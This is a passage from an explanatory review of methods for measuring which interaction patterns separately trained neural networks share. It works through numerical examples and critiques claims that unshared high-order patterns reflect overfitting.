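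Untrained networks show how much agreement arises without learning. Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Across a wide range of matching thresholds, the share of stable features fell sharply and most features were unstable, so the stability they found in the trained model depends on what GPT-2 learned. Many features of the untrained model still received automatic descriptions that predicted their activity well, so a clear description is not enough to show that a feature comes from the network's training.

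The prediction method also needs this control because even a network with random weights preserves a lot of information about its input, and g could use that information to predict some of a trained network's activations. Suppose g accounts for 85 percent of B's variance when it starts from trained network A and 60 percent when it starts from an untrained one. Only the additional 25 points could then count as evidence that A and B learned something in common.

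## Extracting the decision patterns that several networks share

Decision patterns are easier to compare than internal features because they consist of parts of the input, such as the words "not" and "bad", and both networks receive the same inputs. Chen and colleagues could therefore compare networks of different sizes and designs. Their method turns each network's outputs into a list of patterns with numerical effects, then looks for patterns that appear on every list. This is difficult because many different lists can fit the same outputs.

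### From masked inputs to interactions

For one input, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose n parts of the input, such as ten words of a sentence.
2. Make every version of the input in which some of these parts are visible and the rest are masked, meaning that a neutral value takes their place. There are 2ⁿ versions, or 1,024 for ten words.
3. Run each network on every version and record one number. For a classifier, this is the log-odds of the correct label, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives to that label. It is 0 when p is 50 percent and about 2.2 when p is 90 percent.
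4. Calculate an effect for every combination of parts, and keep the combinations with strong ("salient") effects.
5. Find the combinations that are salient in every network.

The effects in step 4 are called interactions. The AND interaction of a set of parts S is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T),

where the sum runs over every set T contained in S, v(T) is the output when only the parts in T are visible, and |S| is the number of parts in S, called the order of the interaction. The formula comes from game theory, where John Harsanyi used it to measure what a coalition gains beyond the gains of the smaller groups within it. For two parts it becomes

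I({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅),

where ∅ means that everything is masked.

Suppose two networks, A and B, judge whether the words "not bad film" come from a positive review. The table lists each network's output when only certain words are visible, and the AND interaction of those words.

| Words | Output of A | Output of B | Effect in A | Effect in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
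| not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bad | −2 | −1.8 | −2 | −1.8 |
| film | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not, bad | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2.8 |
| not, film | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bad, film | −2 | −1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| not, bad, film | 1 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

In network A, "bad" lowers the score by 2 when it is the only visible word, but "not bad" scores 1, so the pair's effect is 1 − 0 − (−2) + 0 = 3. For all three words in network B, the formula gives 1.8 − 1 − 0 + 1.8 + 0 − 1.8 + 0 − 0 = 0.8, so B raises the score further when "film" follows "not bad".

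The effects of all the combinations within a visible set add up to the output for that set. For the full text in network B, −1.8 + 2.8 + 0.8 = 1.8. This is an algebraic identity that holds for any network, trained or not.

### The sharing ratio

Chen and colleagues call an effect salient if it is larger than 5 percent of the strongest effect in the same network. The thresholds are 0.15 for A and 0.14 for B, so A has two salient patterns and B has three. The sharing ratio of a network is

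number of salient patterns found in every network / number of salient patterns in this network.

Both networks have the patterns "bad" and "not bad", but only B has the three-word pattern. The ratio is therefore 2/2 for A and 2/3 for B. Chen and colleagues call this ratio generalization power.

The ratio compares only which words are in a pattern and ignores the size and sign of the effects. A pattern with an effect of 2 in one network and −2 in the other would count as shared. The ratio also gives weak patterns the same weight as strong ones. Weighted by strength, the shared patterns account for 4.6 of B's total of 5.4, or 85 percent, instead of two-thirds. Raising the threshold from 5 to 30 percent would remove B's third pattern and make both ratios 1. In their main comparisons, Chen and colleagues kept the same number of the strongest patterns from each network, which makes the two networks'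 ratios equal.

### How many patterns a network has

Keeping only the salient patterns makes sense if there are few of them. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, proved that there are few under three conditions. The high-order derivatives of the output with respect to the input must be zero, the network's confidence must rise as more of the input becomes visible, and masking must not reduce that confidence too sharply.

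Even network A breaks the second condition. Its average output falls from 0 when no words are visible to −0.67 when one is, because "bad" is misleading without "not". Yet only two of A's eight effects are nonzero, so the conditions are sufficient for a short list but not necessary. Negated sentences are a natural case that the proof does not cover.

Li and Zhang (2023), from the same research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, had already pointed out in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* that interaction effects might be a mere mathematical transformation of the output, since the identity above holds whether or not the interactions mean anything. They proposed that real concepts should be few, recur across inputs and across networks, and consistently push the output towards the same class. In networks trained on tabular data, images and three-dimensional shapes,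 they found about 20 to 80 salient patterns per input, and these patterns mostly met the other criteria too. They describe this as an empirical finding that they cannot prove in general.

Many salient patterns recur across inputs. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) divided 50 photographs of faces with glasses into nine parts, such as the nose and the forehead, and collected the 100 patterns that were most often salient. These included, on average, 83.0 percent of the salient patterns in a photograph. For motorbike shapes, the figure was 68.7 percent. Nine parts allow about 1,000 possible patterns, so 100 random ones would include only about a tenth of the salient patterns. The salient patterns are therefore not just noise in individual inputs.

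Kang (2024), working outside this group, also found in *Learning to Understand* that many real-world functions have few interactions, most of which involve few inputs. With the same number of terms, interactions were up to twice as faithful to the original function as two standard scores for single inputs.

### Two lists for one network

AND interactions describe some behaviour awkwardly. Suppose that network D reads a review containing "boring" and "disappointing", and gives a score of −1 if it sees either word or both. With AND interactions alone, each word has an effect of −1 and the pair has an effect of +1, which cancels the double counting. It is simpler to give D one OR interaction, which takes effect when at least one of its words is visible:

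I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(N∖T).

N is the set of all n parts, and N∖T means that the parts in T are masked and the others visible. An OR interaction is thus an AND interaction with "masked" and "visible" swapped.

Using both kinds makes the description shorter but no longer unique. Chen and colleagues divide every output into an AND part and an OR part:

v_and(T) = ½v(T) + γ_T and v_or(T) = ½v(T) − γ_T.

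The two parts add up to v(T) whatever the value of γ_T. With ten words there are 1,024 of these values to choose, and every choice gives a list of effects that reproduces all the outputs exactly. A good fit is therefore not evidence that a list is the right one. If a researcher described one copy of network D with AND interactions and an identical copy with an OR interaction, the sharing ratios would be 0/3 and 0/1.

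An earlier method, which Chen and colleagues credit to Li and Zhang, chooses the split with the smallest total strength, which is the sum of the effects' absolute values. For network D, the total is 1 with the OR interaction and 3 without it, so the method chooses the OR interaction. But the method does not always produce a unique answer. Suppose network E subtracts 1 for each of the two words, giving −2 when both are visible. One list for E gives "boring" and "disappointing" an effect of −1 each. Another gives the pair an OR interaction of −1 and an AND interaction of −1. Both lists have two patterns and a total strength of 2.

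This ambiguity can explain why the earlier method gave such different results when it was run twice on the same BERT model from different starting values of γ. The table gives the full results for the 100 strongest patterns of each kind.

| Model | Overlap of AND patterns | Overlap of OR patterns |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| BERT-large | 17.8% | 20.9% |

The 21 percent overlap that the paper emphasises is the highest of the four. If the sentences had ten selected words, as in the paper's other sentiment experiments, there were 1,024 possible combinations of each kind, so two random lists of 100 would overlap by 9.8 percent on average. The overlap for BERT-base's AND patterns was barely higher than that.

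The two runs must have either reached different solutions that are equally good, like the two lists for network E, or stopped before reaching a best solution. Better optimisation would solve only the second problem. The effects depend linearly on the γ values, so the total strength is a convex function, shaped like a bowl that may have a flat bottom. Every local minimum of such a function is also a global one. Chen and colleagues therefore cannot be quite right to attribute the low overlap to local minima, by which they mean solutions that no small change can improve even though a better one exists elsewhere.

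### Extracting from several networks at once

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose is to choose the splits for all the networks together. For each combination of parts, their loss counts only the strongest effect in any of the networks:

Σ max |I⁽ⁱ⁾(S)|,

where the maximum is over the networks i, and the sum includes every combination S, once for AND and once for OR. If "not bad" has an effect of 3 in one network and 2.8 in the other, it adds 3 to the loss. If the two effects belonged to different combinations, they would add 5.8. Lists that use the same combinations are therefore cheaper.

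For networks D and E, the joint loss settles the choice between the two lists for E:

| List for D | List for E | Joint loss | Sharing ratios of D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR pair (−1) | "boring" (−1), "disappointing" (−1) | 3 | 0/1 and 0/2 |
| OR pair (−1) | OR pair (−1), AND pair (−1) | 2 | 1/1 and 1/2 |

The second choice is reasonable because both networks respond to either word, and the remaining AND interaction reflects E's stronger response to two words than to one. But the rule for choosing lists raises D's sharing ratio from 0 to 100 percent without changing what either network computes.

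Counting only the strongest effect also leaves a loophole. Suppose that network F subtracts 1 for "boring" and ignores "disappointing", while network G does the reverse. The natural description has one pattern for each network, none of them shared, and a joint loss of 2. The following description reproduces the same outputs:

| Pattern | Effect in F | Effect in G |
|---|---|---|
| "boring" | −0.5 | +0.5 |
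| "disappointing" | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| AND pair | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| OR pair | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Its joint loss is also 2, because each of the four rows adds 0.5. Two networks that respond to different words now appear to share all their patterns.

Chen and colleagues recognised that their loss could produce redundant patterns, so they added a penalty equal to the total strength of all effects in all the networks, multiplied by a number α between 0 and 1. In the example, the natural description adds 2α to the loss and the redundant one adds 4α, so any positive α favours the natural one.

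When Chen and colleagues raised α in steps from 0 to 1 for BERT-base and BERT-large, the sharing ratio fell, while the number of strong patterns changed little. They take this as a sign that the joint part of the loss works as intended. However, the two models did not change between steps, so the sharing ratio depends partly on the researchers' choice of α.

Another part of the method brings the lists closer together. To make the optimisation easier, Chen and colleagues assume that well-trained networks have similar splits. They write each γ as a value common to all the networks plus a correction for each network, and limit the size of the correction.

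### Why errors grow with the order

Small irregularities in a network's outputs can produce large interactions. Suppose that every output v(T) contains an independent random error with variance σ². The interaction of S adds or subtracts one output for each set contained in S, and a set of |S| parts contains 2^|S| such sets, counting the empty set and S itself. Changing the sign of an error does not change its variance, and the variances of independent errors add up. The variance of the interaction's error is therefore

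2^|S| × σ².

The result is the same for OR interactions. The standard deviation of the error is 1.4σ for one word, 2.8σ for three words and 32σ for ten. If σ were 0.3 in the "not bad film" example, the three-word interaction would have a standard deviation of about 0.85, and network B's additional pattern of 0.8 could easily be due to chance. High-order patterns would then match less often even between networks that had learned the same things, so a poor match need not mean that the patterns are overfitted.

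The assumption that errors are independent is a simplification. A trained network usually gives the same output each time for the same input, so "error" here means its erratic responses to odd, partly masked inputs, which may be similar for similar masks. An error that is the same in every output cancels out completely.

Chen and colleagues deal with the problem by letting the extraction adjust each output by up to 2 percent of the difference between the outputs for the full input and the fully masked one. They report that the interactions still match the real outputs well without these adjustments. But small adjustments can greatly change high-order interactions. If the difference is 1, each of the 1,024 outputs for ten words can move by 0.02, which together can change the ten-word interaction by about 20. The adjustments can therefore remove spurious high-order patterns, but the outputs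 also do little to constrain what those patterns are.

Independent researchers found the same problem. The AND formula is known in mathematics as the Möbius transform, and *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier algorithm for finding sparse interactions with this transform fails in practice because the transform amplifies noise. *SPEX* uses a Fourier transform instead, which describes the output as a sum of patterns that change sign with each additional visible part. Every Fourier coefficient is an average over all the masked versions, so the error is equally small at every order. *SPEX* estimates the coefficients from a designed selection of masks, so it can analyse inputs with about 1,000 parts.

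Fourier coefficients are harder to read than AND interactions. The single AND effect of 3 for "not bad", for example, becomes four coefficients, each 0.75 in size. The number of patterns in a network, and so the share of them that another network also has, depends on the transform. Kang and colleagues criticise the transform but do not examine the joint loss or compare networks.

### Results for three pairs of networks

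Chen and colleagues tested their method on three pairs of networks:

| Networks | Task | Inputs | Parts per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base and BERT-large | Judge whether a film review is positive | 200 sentences | Up to 10 words |
| LLaMA and OPT-1.3B | Predict the next word | Openings of documents, usually about 30 words | 10 words |
| ResNet-20 and VGG-16 | Tell the handwritten digit 3 from other digits | 100 images | 8 small patches |

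In all three pairs, the joint method found a higher share of common patterns than the earlier method. Low-order patterns were more likely to be shared than high-order ones.

One sentence in the first experiment compares the film *The Ring* to being out in the Seattle drizzle without rainwear. Chen and colleagues selected ten of its word pieces and kept the 50 strongest patterns from each BERT model. The models had 25 patterns in common with the joint method, a sharing ratio of 50 percent, and 16 with the earlier method, or 32 percent. Two random selections of 50 from the 2,048 possible patterns would have about one in common, so both results are far above this simple estimate of chance.

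The models and the sentence were the same, so the difference between 16 and 25 comes from the extraction method alone. The figure for the earlier method is higher than the 11 to 21 percent overlap between two runs on a single model, but those runs used longer lists and may not have included this sentence, so the figures are not directly comparable. Running the joint method several times on the same pair would show how many of the 25 unmatched patterns in each model stay unmatched.

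The two language models in the second experiment shared more than the two BERT models did. Chen and colleagues found a similarly high overlap between LLaMA and another language model, Aquila-7B. They suggest that networks first learn many incorrect patterns and then forget them, and that larger models do this more completely. The experiments cannot separate the effects of size and task, because LLaMA and OPT-1.3B predicted words while the BERT models classified reviews.

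ResNet-20 and VGG-16 also agreed closely despite their different designs. Chen and colleagues infer from this that a task probably has a set of "ultimate interactions" that well-trained networks approach. One easy task is weak evidence for such a general claim. Both networks classified the digits with 100 percent accuracy, and the experiment considered only eight patches on the digit itself, so the networks had few ways to differ.

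### Larger language models

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues extended their work to newer language models. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The models in each pair descend from different base models, so shared starting weights cannot explain their agreement.

Zhang and colleagues extracted the patterns with the method of Chen and colleagues but used a stricter rule for AND interactions, which had to have the same sign in both models. They also measured the shared part by the strength of the effects instead of the number of patterns. Both pairs of models shared a high proportion, and it was highest for patterns of one or two words or phrases. Zhang and colleagues draw no strong conclusions about patterns of eight to ten words or phrases, of which there were very few.

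The stricter rule makes this better evidence than the earlier comparisons. In the example of networks F and G, it would reject the two single-word patterns with opposite signs but not the other two. However, the comparison covers only cases in which both models gave the highest probability to the same next word. Models that make the same prediction may also share more of the patterns behind it, so the result may not extend to prompts on which their predictions differ.

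Zhang and colleagues also tested how well a short list of interactions summarises a model's outputs. The 100 strongest interactions for an input accounted for about 99.7 percent of the variation in the outputs across all masked versions of that input. They acknowledge that what a network does could be represented in ways other than AND and OR interactions, and that the network may use other kinds of patterns.

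### Sharing produced by the loss itself

Because the joint loss favours common patterns, minimizing it should produce some even when the networks have learned nothing in common. The sharing ratio therefore needs a baseline that measures how many common patterns appear in that case. An untrained network could provide this baseline, as with the prediction method for features, and so could a network trained on a different task.

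A baseline that takes less work would use the outputs that the researchers already have. They could shuffle the words in one network's records, so that its results for "not" replace its results for "film", for example, and then repeat the joint extraction. Shuffling leaves the sizes and orders of that network's effects unchanged but destroys any real correspondence with the other network. Any sharing that remained would come from the method or from chance. The studies of neurons and image dimensions used similar controls, rotating layers or shuffling images.

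Chen and colleagues compared their method with earlier extraction methods but not with a baseline of this kind. The higher sharing ratios show that the joint loss finds common descriptions, as intended, but without the baseline they do not show how much the networks have in common.

### Masking values and the choice of parts

Researchers measure an interaction by replacing parts of the input, so the result depends on what they use as the replacement. Chen and colleagues replaced words with the internal code of a special token and image patches with black ones. For tables and colour photographs, Li and Zhang replaced each variable with its average value. In *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), from the same group, acknowledge that such choices can introduce biases and refer to a method for learning better replacement values.

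Masking with black patches can miss a pattern completely. The digit 3 differs from an 8 mainly in the gaps on its left side, and a network may well rely on those gaps being empty. But the background is already black, so covering a gap with a black patch changes nothing, and every interaction that includes the gap is exactly zero, however important the gap is to the network. This test would therefore not detect a difference in how two networks use the gaps.

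Each additional part doubles the number of masked versions, which limits how many parts can be used. Chen and colleagues report an average of 45 seconds per sentence for the two BERT models. If the time grew in proportion to the number of versions, going from ten words to twenty would raise that to about 13 hours. They therefore left out words with little meaning for the task, and if more than ten remained, they chose among them at random. They labelled the patches for the digits by hand, and Zhang and colleagues also selected the phrases in their prompts by hand.

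The unselected words stay visible, which can change the patterns among the selected ones. Suppose a researcher selects only "bad" and "film" from "not bad film". Because "not" is then always visible, the effect of "bad" in network A changes from −2 to 1 − 0 = +1. In network B, "bad" also has an effect of +1, and the three-word pattern becomes a two-word pattern, "bad film", with an effect of +0.8. B's sharing ratio falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and the list for each network now shows "bad" as making a review more positive.

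## Testing whether unshared decision patterns are overfitted

Chen and colleagues measured how many decision patterns two networks share. Their main experiments did not examine how the unshared patterns behave on new data, so the claim that these patterns are "sometimes over-fitted by a single model" is an interpretation of the mismatch. Testing it requires comparing how the patterns behave on training examples and on new ones.

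Shared patterns can also be overfitted. Both BERT models learned from the same film reviews. If the negative reviews among them happened to mention one actor unusually often, both models could learn to treat the actor's name as a sign of a negative review. The pattern would count as shared, but it would fail on new reviews.

### Two networks trained on separate photographs

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran a stronger test, using two networks with no training examples in common. They split the training photographs of Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small images in 200 categories, into two halves and trained one VGG-16 network on each. They counted a pattern in the first network as generalizable if it was also salient in the second and pushed the score in the same direction.

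| Patterns in the first network | Share of their strength also found in the second |
|---|---|
| One image part | over 70% |
| Six image parts | 32.75% |
| All positive effects | 42.7% |
| All negative effects | 31.6% |

As in the comparison of language models, the shares measure the strength of the effects, not the number of patterns. A positive effect raises the score of the correct category. Training pushes both networks towards that category, which may be why their evidence for it overlaps more than their evidence against it.

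A pattern that recurs in the second network is unlikely to be a memorised detail of particular photographs, because that network was not trained on them. This makes the test more informative than comparing networks with the same training data. A pattern's absence from the second network is much weaker evidence that the first network memorised it, because different valid clues or measurement error could also explain the absence.

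To isolate the effect of the photographs, one could train two networks on the same half with different seeds and compare their patterns in the same way. If they also shared about 33 percent of their six-part strength, the different photographs would explain none of the mismatch. If they shared 60 percent, that would suggest that many six-part patterns depend on the particular photographs in that half. The outcome is hard to guess because, in the experiment by Liang and colleagues, two copies of ResNet-34 trained on separate halves of the bird photographs were more alike than two copies trained on the same data.

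### How the patterns change during training

Much of the argument that high-order patterns (those with many input parts) are overfitted is based on when networks learn them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tracked the patterns through training, using seven networks and six datasets of images, text and three-dimensional shapes (*Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning*, 2024).

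Before training, when the weights are random, middle-order patterns account for most of the strength. In the first phase of training, middle- and high-order patterns weaken and low-order ones grow, until almost all the network's patterns are simple. In the second phase, the network learns patterns of gradually increasing order. The gap between the training loss and the test loss (the network's error on examples it did not train on) stays small during the first phase and widens soon after the second begins. A widening gap is the usual sign of overfitting, so the 2024 study treats the start of the second phase as roughly where overfitting begins.

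The timings match partly because the researchers set the boundary between the phases at the moment the gap began to grow. Their substantive finding is that the patterns are simplest just before that moment.

A network can also improve on new examples while the gap between its training loss and test loss widens. If the training loss falls from 1.0 to 0.2 while the test loss falls from 1.1 to 0.9, the gap grows from 0.1 to 0.7. According to the 2024 study, test accuracy keeps rising in the second phase, and networks learn valid and overfitted patterns at the same time. Some of the more complex patterns could therefore be responsible for the improvement.

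He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Three-Phase Dynamics of Generalization Power of a DNN*, divide the later part of training into a middle phase and a last phase. In the middle phase, the new patterns are more complex and less often shared, but the test loss keeps falling. The network learns mainly complex, unshared patterns only in the last phase, when the test loss may rise. This version fits the accuracy results better, and it implies that learning complex patterns is not always a sign of harm.

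The 2026 study found the same two phases in a VGG-16 trained for 256 passes through Tiny-ImageNet. After eight passes, patterns of one or two parts made up most of the strength. Because a network's output scores grow enormously during training, the researchers divided the strengths by their average over all orders, so the "growth" of high-order patterns is relative to that average. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, offer a mathematical proof of the two phases and report that it predicts the changes in real networks well, but the proof does not show that the complex patterns learned later are wrong.

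### Mislabelled examples and new examples

The 2024 study also tested the link between order and overfitting more directly, by giving 0.17 percent of the training images a wrong label. A network can learn such a label only by memorising something about the image, which is overfitting. The networks used patterns of much higher order for the mislabelled images than for the others.

This is good evidence that memorising tends to involve complex patterns, but it doesn't show that complex patterns tend to be memorised, which is the claim under test. If high-order patterns supplied 80 percent of the strength for mislabelled images and only 20 percent for correctly labelled ones, mislabelled images would still account for only 0.7 percent of all the high-order strength in the training set, because so few images have a wrong label. The other 99.3 percent would come from correctly labelled images,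 and the experiment doesn't test whether their high-order patterns are valid.

The researchers also compared the patterns that a single network uses on training images with those it uses on test images. For each category, they averaged each pattern's effect over the training images and over the test images, then measured how far the two sets of averages overlapped. If a category had one pattern, with an average effect of 0.6 on training images and 0.3 on test images, the similarity would be 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. In all four networks they tested, similarity was lower for patterns of higher order.

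A simple control is to divide the test images at random into two groups and compare them. This would show how fast similarity falls with order when the network has trained on neither group. If it fell just as fast, the decline would reflect how much complex patterns vary from image to image rather than overfitting.

An earlier study's experiments with wrong labels and noisy inputs were not rigorous enough to establish that high-order patterns generalize poorly, according to He and colleagues, who work in the same line of research. They therefore checked each pattern against a second network, in image classifiers and in language models of up to eight billion weights. Higher-order patterns matched less often in most cases. This confirms that networks tend to share fewer of these patterns, but it doesn't establish that the unshared ones are overfitted.

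### Splitting a network's patterns into two curves

Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, tried to separate valid patterns from overfitted ones without a second network. They add up the strength of all patterns of each order, which gives a curve. Their hypothesis is that this curve is the sum of two others:

- A decay-shaped curve for generalizable patterns, which is highest for the simplest patterns and falls as the order rises.
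- A spindle-shaped curve for non-generalizable patterns, which is thin at both ends and thick in the middle.

The formula for the spindle is β × C(αn, m), where n is the number of input parts, m is the order, and C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m parts out of n. With ten parts, there are 10 possible patterns of order one, 252 of order five and one of order ten. The value β sets the height of the curve, and α accounts for the fact that not all parts of an input interact in a trained network. The decay curve also has two adjustable values, and its formula comes from calculating how noise during training would weaken the network's own patterns, especially the complex ones. A computer finds the four values that make the sum of the two curves fit the network best.

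To check the method, Cheng and colleagues deliberately disrupted well-trained networks. In one experiment they added random noise to the weights, and in another they made small changes to the input, calculated to alter the output. The resulting patterns followed a spindle-shaped distribution. As the researchers increased the noise, the fitted spindle grew and the decay curve hardly changed.

The check shows that the method can detect random noise in the weights, but such noise generally worsens a network's results on its training examples, while overfitted patterns improve them. Cheng and colleagues defend using noise in place of overfitting by citing evidence that patterns learned late in training fit a few hard examples and act like noise on most of the others. If so, noise fairly imitates the effect of these patterns on most images, but not on the hard examples that the network learned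 them to fit.

The spindle also follows from how many patterns are possible at each order. The 2024 study proved that if every possible pattern had a random effect of the same typical size, the total strength at each order would be proportional to that number. Any source of many small random effects, including measurement error, would produce such a curve.

A further problem is that Cheng and colleagues calculated the patterns gained during overfitting as the absolute difference between the curves from before and after. If the strength at order four fell from 3 to 2, their formula would count the loss as 1 unit of newly learned patterns.

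Even if the two curves are right, they describe totals rather than individual patterns. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a pattern in the decay-shaped part may fail to generalize and that a pattern in the spindle-shaped part may generalize. Their method therefore cannot determine whether a particular unshared pattern, such as the one that joins "they" and "said", is overfitted.

### Why complex patterns would match less often anyway

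One reason to expect high-order patterns to recur less often, even if neither network has overfitted, is that there are more possible high-order patterns. An image divided into ten parts has 10 possible one-part patterns and 210 possible six-part patterns. If each network had five salient one-part patterns and ten salient six-part ones, all random in position and sign, 25 percent of the one-part patterns would match by chance, but only 2.4 percent of the six-part ones.

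This explains little of the difference. Rescaling the results of the held-out-half test so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement gives about 0.60 for one-part patterns (taking their share as 70 percent) and about 0.31 for six-part patterns.

Measurement noise could matter much more. By the earlier calculation for independent errors, the error in a six-part effect is typically 5.7 times as large as in a one-part effect. The following example uses two networks with exactly the same real patterns:

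1. Each output has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of a measured effect is then 0.14 for one part and 0.8 for six.
2. Every real pattern has an effect of 1 in both networks, and a pattern is salient if its measured effect is larger than 0.5 in either direction.
3. A real one-part pattern passes this threshold almost every time, so nearly all of them match.
4. Of the 210 possible six-part patterns, ten are real. On average, about 8 of them pass the threshold in the first network, along with about 106 of the 200 that have no real effect.
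5. About 34 of these 114 patterns also pass in the second network with the same sign, which is 30 percent.

The two networks have learned the same things and neither has overfitted, yet the shares resemble those in the held-out-half test. The example exaggerates the noise, because the extraction in the 2026 study looks for short lists of patterns and ignores small discrepancies. The study therefore found an average of only 10 to 79 salient patterns of all orders per input, depending on the model. Researchers could measure the remaining noise with the control described earlier, repeating the extraction on one network, this time with slightly different masking values.

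### Shared shortcuts and rare patterns

Both halves of Tiny-ImageNet come from the same source, so any misleading regularity in the collection is likely to be in both. If most of its photographs of cows show grass, both networks may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. The held-out-half test would class this pattern as generalizable, although it fails for a cow on a beach. The new photographs in the second half are of the same kind as those in the first, so the test doesn't measure how well a pattern works on inputs that are out-of-distribution in the ordinary sense.

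The opposite error occurs with valid patterns that are rare. Suppose a pattern appears in only three training photographs, and a network needs at least two of them to learn it. However the photographs are divided, one half of the training set will contain at least two of them and the other at most one, so exactly one of the two networks will learn the pattern. The test will therefore always class it as non-generalizable, even if it is correct for every new photograph in which it appears.

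Rare patterns are also likely to be complex, since a specific combination of six parts occurs less often than any one of them. High-order patterns would therefore be shared less if networks learned many correct but unusual details. Common patterns could also be correct but unshared if a category has several good clues and each network learns only some of them, as in the multi-view theory.

He and colleagues recognise part of this problem. Because one comparison network may not learn every valid pattern, they consider using several. But a pattern may then appear in only some of them, and they concede that this makes the boundary between generalizable and non-generalizable patterns unclear.

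### Removing the unshared patterns

A direct test would be to remove the unshared patterns and measure how the network's accuracy changes. The patterns' effects add up to the network's score for each category, so a researcher can subtract the effects of the unshared patterns and see which category then scores highest.

He and colleagues removed the effects of non-generalizable patterns from the output scores of networks for several tasks, and concluded that learning such patterns contributes directly to overfitting. However, they decided which patterns were generalizable by comparing each network with one trained on the test examples and their correct answers, which can make the result circular.

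For example, suppose the first network is scoring a test photograph of a dog. One of its patterns adds 1 to the score for "dog" and another subtracts 2, so the total is −1 and the network rejects the right answer. The second network was trained on this photograph and learned to call it a dog, so it probably lacks the negative pattern. Removing that unshared pattern from the first network raises its score to +1. This improvement comes from information about the test answers, and it would occur even if the negative pattern were sensible and helped with most other photographs.

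Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* They pruned two CIFAR-10 classifiers, deleting weights step by step without retraining, and recorded which patterns survived with the same sign.

| Share of weights pruned (ResNet-56 / VGG-19) | Accuracy | Strength left in patterns of 1–3 parts | Strength left in patterns of 4 or more parts |
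|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 14.6% / 59.8% | about 92.1% | about 82% | about 30% |
| 39.7% / 77.4% | about 10.3% | about 10% | about 1% |

Light pruning removed most of the high-order strength and left accuracy unchanged. The networks could evidently do without those patterns, but that is not the same as their being overfitted. Li and colleagues also measured how far the removed effects cancelled out, using

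κ = 1 − |sum of the effects| / sum of their absolute values.

For example, effects of +1 and −0.9 give a κ of 1 − 0.1/1.9, or about 0.95. After light pruning, κ was about 0.96, so the removed patterns had almost no combined influence on the score. This is consistent with measurement noise and suggests that many high-order patterns are closer to irrelevant than harmful.

Pruning also cannot isolate the effect of one kind of pattern, because deleting weights changes all the patterns at once. Some of the high-order patterns that seemed to disappear may not have been removed. If they are noisy, a slight change to the network would be enough to make them fail the matching rule. The heavier pruning destroyed patterns of every order, so the collapse in accuracy cannot be attributed to the loss of the simple ones alone.

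Li and colleagues also mention preliminary work in which they trained two networks together and penalised patterns that only one of them had. The patterns became more generalizable by their measure, and the networks kept their performance at higher pruning levels. Training of this kind could provide a better test than pruning, provided that the researchers also compare accuracy on training images, new images and images from a different source. The possible explanations predict different results when the unshared patterns are gone:

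| Unshared patterns are mainly | Accuracy on training images | Accuracy on new images from the same source | Accuracy on images from a different source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitted | falls | stays the same or rises | stays the same or rises |
| Noise that cancels out | stays the same | stays the same | stays the same |
| Valid but learned by one network | falls | falls | falls |
| Shortcuts learned by one network | falls | falls | rises |

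None of the networks used to decide which patterns are shared should have trained on the images in the accuracy tests. The experiment would also need a comparison that removes shared patterns of the same order and total strength as the unshared ones. Otherwise, a change in accuracy might only show that removing a large part of any network's score affects its answers.

### Early layers and the images that confuse a network

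Unshared patterns may also have sources other than overfitting and unusual inputs. In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trace them to the weights of a network's early layers, those nearest the input. They call an input "confusing" if the network represents it with non-generalizable patterns. Two networks with different early weights usually have completely different sets of confusing inputs, even if the networks perform about equally well. The weights of later layers, and even the architecture, have much less effect on which inputs are confusing.

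This may be compatible with the earlier finding that the layers nearest the input are among the most similar in separately trained networks. Every later layer depends on the output of the early ones, so a small difference in the early layers could change how the whole network handles a particular image.

The finding makes "out-of-distribution" a doubtful name for unshared patterns. Whether a photograph is out-of-distribution in the ordinary sense depends on the training data. If two networks trained on the same data each do poorly on photographs that the other handles well, the photographs alone cannot fully explain the failures. Retraining from a new random start would change which photographs are difficult.

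## What disagreement between the networks' answers shows

The simplest way to compare two networks is to look only at their answers, not their features or decision patterns. The disagreement rate is the share of inputs on which the two networks give different answers. Measuring it doesn't require correct labels, so researchers have tried to use it to estimate how often networks are wrong.

If two networks each misclassify 10 of 100 photographs, their disagreement rate can be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent. It is 0 if they give the same wrong answers to the same 10 photographs, and 20 percent if they never misclassify the same photograph.

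In the earlier example of car photographs, the headlight network and the wheel network disagree on 20 percent of the new photographs, while two headlight networks never disagree.

### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Two accurate networks agree on most inputs simply because both are usually right. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure called error consistency. They count two networks as agreeing on an input if both are right or both are wrong. If the networks have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

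p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

Error consistency is then

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

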